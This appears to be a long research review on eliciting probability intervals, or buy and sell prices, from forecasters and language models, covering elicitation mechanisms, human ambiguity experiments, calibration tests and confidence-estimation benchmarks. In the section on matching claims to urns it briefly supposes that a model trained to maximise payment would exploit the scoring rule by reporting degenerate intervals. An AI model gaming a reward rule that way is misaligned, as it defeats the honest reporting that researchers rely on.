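A forecaster with a credal set often can't rank two reports, because each is better under some of the distributions in the set. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the impossibility to this indecision and let the decision-maker who will use the forecast resolve it. Before the forecaster reports, the decision-maker announces a rule for combining the distributions, such as averaging them or planning for the worst case. The decision-maker then acts on the report and pays the forecaster a share of the earnings.

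Under this scheme the forecaster can never earn more by lying, but it may earn just as much. If the decision-maker has said it will act on the midpoint, then reports of "0.50 to 0.70", "0.40 to 0.80" and "exactly 0.60" all lead to the same action and the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that every announced rule has this weakness if it respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever all the distributions do. In their solution, the decision-maker picks its rule at random after receiving the report, and the forecaster knows only how likely each rule is.

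For example, the decision-maker might act on a random point between the two prices and receive the Brier penalty for that point. If a forecaster with an interval from 0.50 to 0.70 reports exactly 0.60, its expected penalty is about 0.003 higher than if it had reported honestly. But this calculation assumes that the forecaster weighs its own distributions according to the decision-maker's random draw. If it instead compares the two reports under each of its distributions, the expected penalty for reporting 0.60 is about 0.003 lower every time, because the random draw only adds noise to a wide report. The scheme therefore works for a forecaster that resolves ambiguity the way the decision-maker does, and it is unclear why a language model would do that. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

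### Random prices

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism (1964) elicits a person's price for a good by having any trade take place at a randomly drawn price. *An augmented Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism for transaction cycles* (Weber, 2012) describes the procedure for both buyers and sellers. A buyer states the most it would pay, and then the experimenter draws a price. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the buyer gets the good at the drawn price. A seller states the least it would accept, and sells at the drawn price if that is at least as high.

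The stated price decides whether a trade happens but doesn't set the price of the trade. Suppose a ticket is worth 0.60 to a buyer. Stating 0.70 could make it pay 0.65, and stating 0.50 could make it miss a chance to buy at 0.55. It therefore can't do better than stating 0.60, and the same reasoning holds for a seller.

The guarantee holds for each price separately. An agent with an interval from 0.50 to 0.70 that judges every trade by its worst case will truthfully state 0.50 as a buyer and 0.70 as a seller. But if it expects payment for both answers, it does better by stating 0.60 for both. If prices are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its average profit is 34 cents instead of 33 when the claim is true, and 14 instead of 13 when it is false.

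Experimenters usually pay for one randomly chosen question, which only halves the extra cent. Bade (2015), in *Randomization devices and the elicitation of ambiguity-averse preferences*, warns that people who dislike unknown chances may use the random choice of question as a hedge. In *Randomize at your own Risk* (2022), Baillon, Halevy and Li found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects treated the separate questions as a single problem. In *Experimental elicitation of ambiguity attitude using the random incentive system* (2022), the same researchers suggest choosing the paid question at random before the subject answers, which should work if subjects also think about the experiment in that order. With a language model, the researcher has a simpler option, which is to ask each question in a separate conversation that mentions only one payment.

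Resale also distorts the answers. A buyer that knows it will get a chance to sell the ticket back at a second random price bids too much in order to reach that stage. By Weber's formula, a risk-neutral buyer that values the ticket at 0.60 would bid 0.68. In practice, sellers' stated prices can also depend on the highest price the experimenter might draw, which shouldn't matter in theory, as Bohm, Linden and Sonnegard (1997) found in *Eliciting Reservation Prices*.

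### Matching a claim to an urn

Even if an agent bets truthfully, its bets may not reveal its probability interval, because they also depend on how cautious it is. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, consider people who value a bet by a weighted average of its lowest and highest probability of winning. The weight on the lowest, α, measures caution. Suppose someone values a bet on a claim the same as a 66% chance of winning, and a bet against it the same as a 26% chance. These values are consistent with both an interval from 0.50 to 0.90 if α is 0.6 and an interval from 0.65 to 0.75 if α is 0.9.

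This affects the method of asking for buy prices on a claim and its negation. Here the two prices add up to 0.08 less than 1, and this shortfall is smaller than either interval's width. Under this model of choice, the shortfall is the true width multiplied by 2α − 1, so it equals the width only for a completely cautious agent.

Abdellaoui and colleagues remove α by comparing the claim with an urn whose contents are only partly known. The urn holds 100 balls, with a stated minimum number of red and of blue, and the rest could be either color. The experimenter adjusts the two minimums until the person is indifferent between betting on the claim and on red, and also between betting against the claim and on blue. If the urn then has at least 50 red and at least 10 blue balls, the chance of red is between 0.50 and 0.90, and so is the person's probability for the claim. Caution affects both sides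 of each comparison equally and cancels out, provided the person is as cautious about urns as about claims.

Three experiments tested the method on a total of 233 students. For each event, students chose one bet from each of up to 12 pairs, then checked and corrected the resulting interval with a two-cursor slider. Each student received €10, plus €20 if they won a bet chosen at random from their answers.

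In the first experiment, 101 students considered bags of 100 green and yellow chips. They knew only the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, of which a quarter or a half were green. Each student also stated intervals directly for some of the bags. The median widths were:

| Earlier draws | Half green: from choices | Half green: stated | Quarter green: from choices | Quarter green: stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
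| 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The median stated width for the half-green bags was 0.50 at every sample size. The widths inferred from choices shrank much more as students saw more draws. Of the 101 students, 94 had a wider interval after 4 draws than after 100. Stated intervals were significantly wider than inferred ones only at 100 draws, and the two widths were weakly correlated across students (0.23). If models resemble people here, asking them directly for lower and upper probabilities could overstate their ignorance on the questions they know most about.

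The other experiments used real events. Eighty students in Paris bet on winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney. The median of their average interval widths was 0.23 for Paris and 0.28 for Sydney, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Fifty-two business students bet on other candidates' marks in two entrance exams they had also taken. Their intervals were significantly wider for a text-summary exam with a reputation for unpredictable marking than for maths (0.14 against 0.09). This is weaker evidence about ignorance than the results with the bags, because marks that are hard to predict may also involve more chance.

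The method is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Honesty is best in each choice between two bets, but the reported interval also determines which choices can count for payment. A student who exploited this would always report 0 to 0, 0 to 1 or 1 to 1. Only one student reported these intervals for more than half of the events. A model trained to maximise its payment might exploit the rule more often.

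### Imaginary money and training rewards

All these guarantees assume that the agent wants the payment. A model told in a prompt that it will earn imaginary dollars receives nothing, so the payment rule works only as an instruction. The rule may still help by clarifying what the researcher means by a price. But the proof that honesty maximises profit then shows only what prices a model would output if it followed the instruction perfectly.

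A reward in training is different because it changes the model. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains Qwen3-32B, an open model, to forecast events whose outcomes are known by the time of scoring. The model forecasts each event four times, separately, and each forecast earns a reward based on a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. Training makes the model more likely to produce forecasts that score above the average of the four. This gives the model a real incentive, but only for a single probability.

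If the method is extended to two prices, no reward that depends only on the prices and the outcome can train a model to quote a wider spread when it has less information. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of fair coins and thousands of coins with unknown biases, each tossed once, and both groups land heads half the time. Any pair of prices then earns the same average reward in both groups. The prices that earn the most for fair coins also earn the most for the others, so training does not favor a wider spread for coins with unknown biases. Used as such a reward, Singh and colleagues' random rule would push the spreads for both groups to zero.

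Tossing each coin several times would help. An unknown coin that has landed heads nine times in ten will probably land heads again, and a reward can use that pattern to penalise a model that was too sure the chance of heads was 0.50.

### Opposing pressures on the spread

Dragonevskiy proposes to train spreads with one pressure to narrow them and another to widen them. A term that rewards accurate or informative intervals would narrow them, while automated traders would penalize spreads narrower than the model can support. Some traders would look for sets of prices that guarantee a profit. Others, called calibration bettors, would bet on claims whose truth the trainers can check. If a model quoted 0.49 and 0.51 on a group of claims of which 70% were true, a calibration bettor could buy at 0.51 and gain 19 cents per ticket on average.

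The proposal also covers claims the model has not priced. A linear program can find the lowest and highest probabilities that the model's prices on other claims allow. Dragonevskiy considers a wide interval an honest expression of ignorance, as long as the quoted intervals together avoid sure loss.

Dragonevskiy conjectures that these pressures would balance when each spread equals the model's epistemic uncertainty about the claim, given the checkable claims and their logical relations to it. In a simple case like repeated tosses of one coin, the spread would equal the width of a credible interval, a range that contains the coin's bias with a chosen probability. The conjecture is unproven, and as of September 2026 Dragonevskiy had trained models to give single probabilities but not spreads. The first runs lacked the calibration term, and half of them ended in uninformative answers.

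Even in the simple case, the conjecture doesn't specify which credible interval the spread should match. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, 50 heads in 100 tosses give a 95% interval about 0.19 wide and a 50% interval about 0.07 wide. The relative strength of the pressures would presumably decide which width the spread matches. If so, a spread of 0.10 would mean little except in comparison with the same model's other spreads.

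The outcome would also depend on what the bettors know. A bettor that sees one toss of each unknown coin can't make money from a model that quotes 0.50 for both prices, so nothing would widen the spread. A bettor that knows every answer would drive the prices to 0 and 1, like the expert trader in Schervish and colleagues' example. The spread would settle at the model's own uncertainty only if the bettors knew enough to profit when the prices were too close together, but not so much that the model lost money on any spread narrower than 0 to 1.

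## What would show that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty?

A model could routinely quote two different prices regardless of its epistemic uncertainty, so the existence of a spread doesn't show that it measures this uncertainty. The table lists five tests of whether it does. In the formulas, *b* and *s* are the buy and sell prices, and *w* is the spread.

| Test | Formula | What a pass rules out |
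| --- | --- | --- |
| Add relevant evidence | *w* falls as the number of observations grows | A fixed margin between the prices |
| Add known randomness | *w* stays the same | A spread that follows total uncertainty |
| Compare claims the model can and cannot know | average *w* is higher for the unknowable claims | A spread that ignores the subject |
| Compare prices with outcomes | average *b* ≤ share of claims that are true ≤ average *s* | Prices that are too high or too low overall |
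| Compare right and wrong answers | chance that *w* is wider for a wrong answer than for a right one > 0.5 | A spread unrelated to errors |

### Changing what the model knows

Walley's model of drawing marbles from a bag with unknown contents shows how fast a spread might narrow. After *n* draws with replacement, *h* of them red, the prices of a ticket on red for the next draw are

The buy price is *b* = *h* / (*n* + *c*) and the sell price is *s* = (*h* + *c*) / (*n* + *c*), so the spread is *w* = *c* / (*n* + *c*).

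The constant *c* sets how slowly the prices converge, and Walley suggested a value of at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). With *c* = 2, the spread is 1 before any draws, 0.33 after 4 draws, 0.09 after 20 and 0.02 after 100. The students in Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment had much wider intervals at each of these sample sizes. Because *c* can be chosen freely, a language model doesn't have to match the formula, but its spread should fall as the draws accumulate. Draws from a different bag shouldn't narrow the spread, so showing the model the same number of them is a useful control.

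In this formula the spread depends on the number of draws, not on how many were red, so after the same number of draws a bag that is half red gets the same spread as one that is nearly all red. A direct test of known randomness is to tell the model that a bag holds 100 marbles and vary the stated number of red ones from 10 to 50. Both prices should equal the stated proportion each time, so the spread should be zero.

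Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a letter puzzle, using stated probabilities rather than prices. They showed GPT-5-mini example pairs of strings in which a hidden rule turned the first string into the second, then asked it for the output for a new string. Each output letter had some chance of appearing in lower case. They varied the evidence by changing the number of example pairs while keeping the chance of lower case at 25%. They varied the randomness by raising that chance from 0 to 50% while keeping the number of pairs at 80.

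The scoring ignored case, so random lower-case letters never made an answer wrong. This weakens the randomness test, because a score that only predicted errors could also stay flat as randomness increases. A model that always quotes the same spread would pass the test too. A flat spread therefore does little to show that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty, unless it also narrows as the model gets more evidence.

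A researcher can draw claims that a model cannot know from events after its training data ends or from facts private to a user. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives both as examples of information a model hasn't learned. The model must be unsure of the probability as well as the outcome. It can't know how a fair coin landed in a locked room, but it knows the chance of heads, so its spread should be zero. The two groups of claims should also look alike, or the model may just have learned to quote wide spreads whenever a question mentions a recent date.

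### Comparing prices with outcomes

A set of single probabilities is calibrated if their sum equals the number of claims that turn out true. Höltgen (2026) extends this to intervals in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. The extension, *imprecise calibration*, requires the number of true claims to be at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. Dividing all three quantities by the number of claims gives the formula in the table of tests.

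Suppose a model answers ten questions and, for each one, quotes prices for a ticket that pays out if its answer is right. The last column gives the error rate if the model answers only the question in that row and those above it.

| Answer | Buy | Sell | Midpoint | Spread | Result | Error rate so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.04 | right | 0% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 | right | 0% |
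| C | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.08 | right | 0% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | right | 0% |
| E | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.12 | wrong | 20% |
| F | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.16 | right | 17% |
| G | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | right | 14% |
| H | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.24 | right | 12.5% |
| I | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.28 | wrong | 22% |
| J | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 | wrong | 30% |

The average buy price is 0.69 and the average sell price is 0.85. The model passes because 70% of its answers are right, which falls between the two. But among the five answers with the narrowest spreads, the average prices are 0.86 and 0.94, and only 80% are right. The model was overconfident on these five, which the averages over all ten answers don't show. With five answers this could easily be luck, but on a larger set a researcher should check calibration separately for narrow and wide spreads.

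A model that always quotes 0 and 1 can't fail a calibration test, because the share of true claims is always between those prices. Höltgen points this out about the definition, so a researcher has to judge the width of the intervals as well as their calibration.

A narrow spread isn't proof of knowledge either. If 70% of a model's answers are right, it can quote 0.70 as both prices for every answer. It then passes with a spread of zero, although its prices don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a model that always reports the overall frequency as its single probability is calibrated but ignores everything specific to the case.

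The most common calibration measure for single probabilities is *expected calibration error*. A researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and computes

expected calibration error = the sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|.

Calibration error needs one number per answer, so here it applies to the midpoints but not the spreads. It also depends on the choice of bins. For the ten midpoints above, it is 0.22 with bins 0.10 wide and 0.07 with a single bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) discuss this sensitivity in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and note that a model can push the error toward zero by always stating its overall accuracy.

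*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier et al., 2025) proposes a stricter test for credal sets. For each case, a neural network combines the set's predictions into one, using weights that can vary by case. A statistical test then compares the calibration error of these combined predictions with the error expected from chance alone. Applied to two prices, the method checks whether some way of picking one number between each claim's buy and sell prices is calibrated. If none is, some intervals must miss the true probabilities. Passing doesn't show that every interval contains the true probability, because predictions can be calibrated and still be wrong about individual cases. Buy and sell prices of 0 and 1 would also pass, since every probability lies between them.

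### Ranking errors

Here, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a wider spread than a random right one. The three wrong and seven right answers form 21 wrong-right pairs, and the wrong answer has the wider spread in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. It depends only on the order of the spreads, so doubling every spread wouldn't change it.

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty score is low enough. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those. If the model in the example answers only when its spread is at most 0.10, its coverage is 40% and its risk is zero. With a limit of 0.25, it answers eight questions and gets one wrong, for a risk of 12.5%. If it answers every question, its risk is 30%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible limit gives the *risk–coverage curve*. With a good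 score, the curve stays low until coverage is high, though it doesn't have to rise steadily. In the example, risk falls from 20% to 12.5% as coverage goes from 50% to 80%.

### The midpoint confound

The spread does well in these results, but no better than the midpoint. Ranking the ten answers by either one gives the same order, and so the same AUROC and risk–coverage curve.

Some overlap is unavoidable, because prices can't go below 0 or above 1. Call the midpoint *m*. The buy price is *m* − *w*/2 and must be at least 0, so *w* ≤ 2*m*. The sell price is *m* + *w*/2 and must be at most 1, so *w* ≤ 2(1 − *m*). Together these give

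*w* ≤ 2 × the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*.

A midpoint of 0.50 allows any spread up to 1, but a midpoint of 0.95 allows at most 0.10.

This limit on the spread is tightest where a well-calibrated model makes the fewest mistakes. If a model's midpoints are calibrated and it bets on the likelier side of each claim, its probability of losing is the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*, which is exactly half the maximum spread. So even if the model chose its spread at random between zero and the maximum, wide spreads would still tend to go with errors.

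The evidence test has the same problem, because more evidence often pushes the midpoint toward 0 or 1, which forces the spread to narrow. Yang and colleagues' puzzle may have this problem, since the model made fewer errors as it saw more examples. Drawing from a bag that is half red avoids it, because the midpoint should stay near 0.50 while the spread narrows.

The decisive test is therefore whether the spread adds anything to the midpoint. One way to find out is to compare claims with nearly equal midpoints, say around 0.70, and see whether those with wider spreads go wrong more often. Another is to fit a model such as

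log-odds of an error = *f*(*m*) + *γw*

and check on new questions whether including *w* improves the predictions. The function *f* should be flexible. If it were a straight line, the spread could get credit for a curve in the relationship between midpoints and errors.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this approach to a different signal. Adding a prediction of whether a question was ambiguous to existing uncertainty scores improved error prediction across models and datasets. The existing scores, even in combination, evidently lacked some information useful for predicting errors, and testing the ambiguity signal alone could not have shown this.

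### Errors are not ignorance

A spread can measure epistemic uncertainty perfectly and still predict errors badly. Suppose a model bets on 100 tosses of coins known to be fair and on 100 factual claims. For the coins, its buy and sell prices are both 0.50, and it loses 50 bets. It has more epistemic uncertainty about the claims, where its midpoint is 0.90 and its spread is 0.15, but it loses only 10 bets. Counting ties as half, the spread's AUROC for lost bets is 0.26, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The spread is still a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty, because the coins' probabilities are already known.

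Comparing claims with equal midpoints removes the confound, but errors still don't measure ignorance. A model can expect to lose half its bets on a fair coin and half on a coin of unknown bias, so the difference between its spreads for the two coins doesn't help predict which bets will lose. More generally, the spread can predict errors better than the midpoint does only if the midpoints are miscalibrated in a way that varies with the spread. If the spread doesn't improve the predictions, it may be useless, or the midpoints may already be as good as they can be.

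A better outcome to predict is how much the model has left to learn. Among claims with the same midpoint, the midpoint should move further for those with wider spreads when the researcher supplies relevant evidence. Where the researcher can find out the true probability, the midpoints of claims with wider spreads should also be further from it on average.

### Reference probabilities

For most questions, nobody knows the true probability. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, construct a substitute for questions with several right answers. Let *p*\* be the true distribution over answers and *p* the model's distribution. They split the model's total uncertainty, measured as cross-entropy, into two parts:

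cross-entropy(*p*\*, *p*) = entropy(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*).

The entropy is the aleatoric part. Tomov and colleagues treat the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the epistemic part. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two differ more.

To estimate *p*\*, they count how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and use a language-processing model to check that the passages state the fact. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63. A model that gives each princess 0.50 has a divergence of 0.06. A model that gives Elsa 0.95 has a higher divergence, 0.38, even though it looks more certain.

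A proof shows that no score computed from the model's distribution *p* alone can reliably separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a model gives two answers 0.50 each, the divergence between the true distribution and *p* is zero when the true distribution is also even, and 0.69 when only one answer is correct. Any score based on *p* is the same in both cases. A spread can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty only if it contains information that the single probabilities don't.

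When a question has exactly one right answer, the entropy of *p*\* is zero and the divergence depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, so a single score can work well. Tomov and colleagues found that single scores did work well on such questions but fell close to chance on ambiguous ones. Tests limited to single-answer questions are therefore unlikely to reveal any advantage of the spread.

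Researchers score a method against this reference with a *concordance index*, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. Yang and colleagues used it to compare their interval scores with single scores.

One weakness of the reference is that it uses Wikipedia in place of training data that AI companies don't publish. Another is that nobody has shown that a model's probabilities would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. However, Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions when they counted in other collections of text. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) also uses the counts, on the grounds that disagreement between human annotators can reflect mistakes as well as real ambiguity.

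A more serious problem for ticket prices is that an answer's frequency in people's responses is not its probability of being correct. Asked for one essential component of the fire triangle, a model could correctly say heat, fuel or oxygen. The counts give heat a probability of 0.35, but a ticket on "heat is a component of the fire triangle" is worth the full dollar.

The divergence also measures how wrong a model is, while the spread is supposed to measure its epistemic uncertainty. A model with no information about a coin might give heads a probability of 0.50, and the coin might be fair. The divergence is then zero, but a spread of 1 is still appropriate. A good spread can therefore match the divergence only on average.

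Simulated cases avoid the need to estimate *p*\*. Dai and colleagues wrote programs that generate peer reviews, company finances and security audits, and worked out the exact probability of each outcome given the facts in a short memo. One company, for instance, has a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts. The model sees the memo and some past cases with their outcomes, but not the probabilities.

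Dai and colleagues evaluated single probabilities, but their cases could also be used to test spreads. A researcher could check whether the exact probability for each memo lies between the two prices, and whether midpoints tend to be further from it when spreads are wider. The researcher could also add evidence by supplying more past cases, or add randomness by leaving facts out of the memos, although leaving facts out might also make the pattern harder to learn. Of the references discussed here, this one seems the most suitable for testing a spread, although its cases are invented.

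### Is there one thing to measure?

All these tests assume that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are distinct, but Kirchhof and colleagues argue that researchers define them in contradictory ways. Suppose a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means the number of possibilities left. The prices would be 0 and 1, so the spread fits the first definition, and someone who holds the second would say that it measures the wrong thing.

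Conversations make aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even harder to separate. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. If the model has to answer immediately, more knowledge about films won't tell it which date the user wants, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. If it can ask which country the user means, the same uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) likewise calls the two-way split too crude for language models, though possibly useful as a starting point.

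Separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may end up measuring the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with a wide range of machine-learning methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The spread would have the same problem if it added no information beyond the midpoint.

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, but they recommend that researchers say exactly what they mean by them and what they plan to use the estimates for. For the spread, that means naming the information that would count as reducing the model's ignorance, such as more draws from the bag or an answer to a follow-up question. Researchers can then test the prediction that wider spreads go with larger movements in the midpoint, without settling which uncertainty is irreducible.

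## How good are single-number confidence signals?

A spread is worth asking for only if it adds something to a single number. Researchers already have several single numbers to choose from:

| Signal | How it works | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a probability that its answer is right | One reply |
| Token-probability confidence | The researcher looks up the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer | Access to token probabilities |
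| P(True) | The model judges whether a given answer is true, and the score is the probability of the token "true" | Access to token probabilities and a second prompt |
| Sample agreement | The researcher asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree | Several replies |

Two replies can give the same answer in different words, so a common measure of agreement, *semantic entropy*, groups the replies by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. With five replies, it is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five differ.

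Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), when researchers found the token probabilities of newly pre-trained models fairly well calibrated. Further training on human feedback made these probabilities less well calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained this way. More recent results are less favourable to stated confidence.

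### Confidence in the model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The study used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option. Instruction tuning raised the average expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, and putting the question in the usual chat format raised it further, to 0.22. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points over the same two steps.

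Asking for confidence explicitly gave even larger errors, averaging 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for stated percentages. Part of this difference comes from the experimental design. The probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 1, so they average at most 25%, and exactly 25% of the options are right. For the other two methods, the researchers presented each option in turn as the model's own answer and asked how likely it was to be right. Those four ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, and they typically totaled two or three times that. The error in stated percentages is probably smaller when a model rates only the answer it chose.

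The main experiment presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern on maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. Models were better calibrated when the answer appeared as the user's, so a researcher who asks for ticket prices should probably put the claim in the user's message rather than have the model price its own answer.

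Models are also overconfident about events they can't have memorised. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of late 2025 on 300 questions from the Kalshi exchange, all resolved after the models' training data ended. Although prompted to be calibrated, the models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%.

Nel's other calibration figures are harder to trust. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40% of the questions. It was right on 65%, so it was evidently giving its confidence in its own answer, whether "yes" or "no". A prompt that asks for two prices leaves even more room for this kind of misunderstanding.

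### Asking more than once

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's written replies. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3 on 500 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives average results for the three datasets with open-ended questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

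| Method | Replies | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One stated confidence | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Stated probabilities for a list of answers | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 5, plus the answer | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Stated probabilities for a list, averaged | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

In the list method, the model gives several candidate answers with probabilities that sum to 1, including one for "none of the above". With a single reply, the method ranked answers about as well as semantic entropy did with five. Wang and Zhang suggest that it works because the model has to compare alternatives instead of judging one answer. The probability on "none of the above" is an ordinary probability that some unlisted answer is right, not a spread.

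The benefit was largest where models were most overconfident. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the smaller Qwen3 model got 26% right, and its single stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.64. The list method reduced this error to 0.20, and averaging five lists reduced it to 0.08. On questions about a conversation, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and its single stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.01. Averaging five replies raised the error to 0.11, probably because a few replies disagreed with the rest and lowered the confidence of answers that were mostly right.

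SteerConf, which narrowly had the highest average AUROC (also 0.83), comes closest to using a range. It asks the same question under prompts that urge different degrees of caution, then multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors. One shrinks as the confidences vary more, and the other shrinks as the answers vary more. Suppose five prompts produce confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 0.70, the factor for varying confidences is 0.83 and the factor for agreement is 0.80, so the final score is 0.47. The comparison doesn't test the value of the spread, because it doesn't show how much the variation in confidence contributes beyond the average. The method also made GPT-5-mini badly underconfident, apparently because the model lowered its confidence too much in response to the most cautious prompt.

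No method was best everywhere. On a multiple-choice dataset, the method with the highest AUROC (0.86) has the model write an explanation for every option and then compare them. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69.

These results suggest that a spread should be compared with methods that use the same number of replies. Two prices from two separate replies should be compared with other two-reply methods rather than with a single stated confidence, and an interval built from five runs should be compared with an average over five runs. Otherwise, an apparent advantage of the spread could come from asking the model more often.

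### Training one number to be right

The methods above take the model as it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state better confidences. Training for reasoning usually rewards a model for a right answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward:

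reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true probability, so for any given answer the model does best by reporting that probability. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, it could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, can still earn more than an honest 50–50 guess because the penalty on the guess can outweigh its reward for correctness.

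The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model received a set of paragraphs with each question, and they had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Training and signal | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: calibration error |
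| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After the usual training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier reward fixed most of this and barely lowered accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA instead of 63.0%. Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better but were badly calibrated. The model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens have a probability close to 1 by the time it writes them.

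The Brier-trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, far below the 0.34 of a model that wrote an analysis but had the usual training, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On maths problems, another training run cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, though a separate classifier was equally well calibrated and ranked answers better.

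This single number is hard for the spread to beat at predicting errors, but it can't show why the model is unsure. Damani and colleagues note that their formulation doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

They also had the trained model analyse the same answer several times, and its confidence usually varied little. But its calibration error averaged 0.21 on the unfamiliar datasets. Ranges built from repeated runs of this model would probably be too narrow to account for errors of that size.

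### Stakes and "confidence bets"

In Todasco's experiment, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max bet on whether six other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. They started with 1,000,000 coins, bet over four rounds of 25 questions, and learned the results after each round. The full results by stake size were:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
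| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

The same models were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% of the time in matched runs without betting. That difference could easily be chance, so the main benefit of betting was the information in the stakes.

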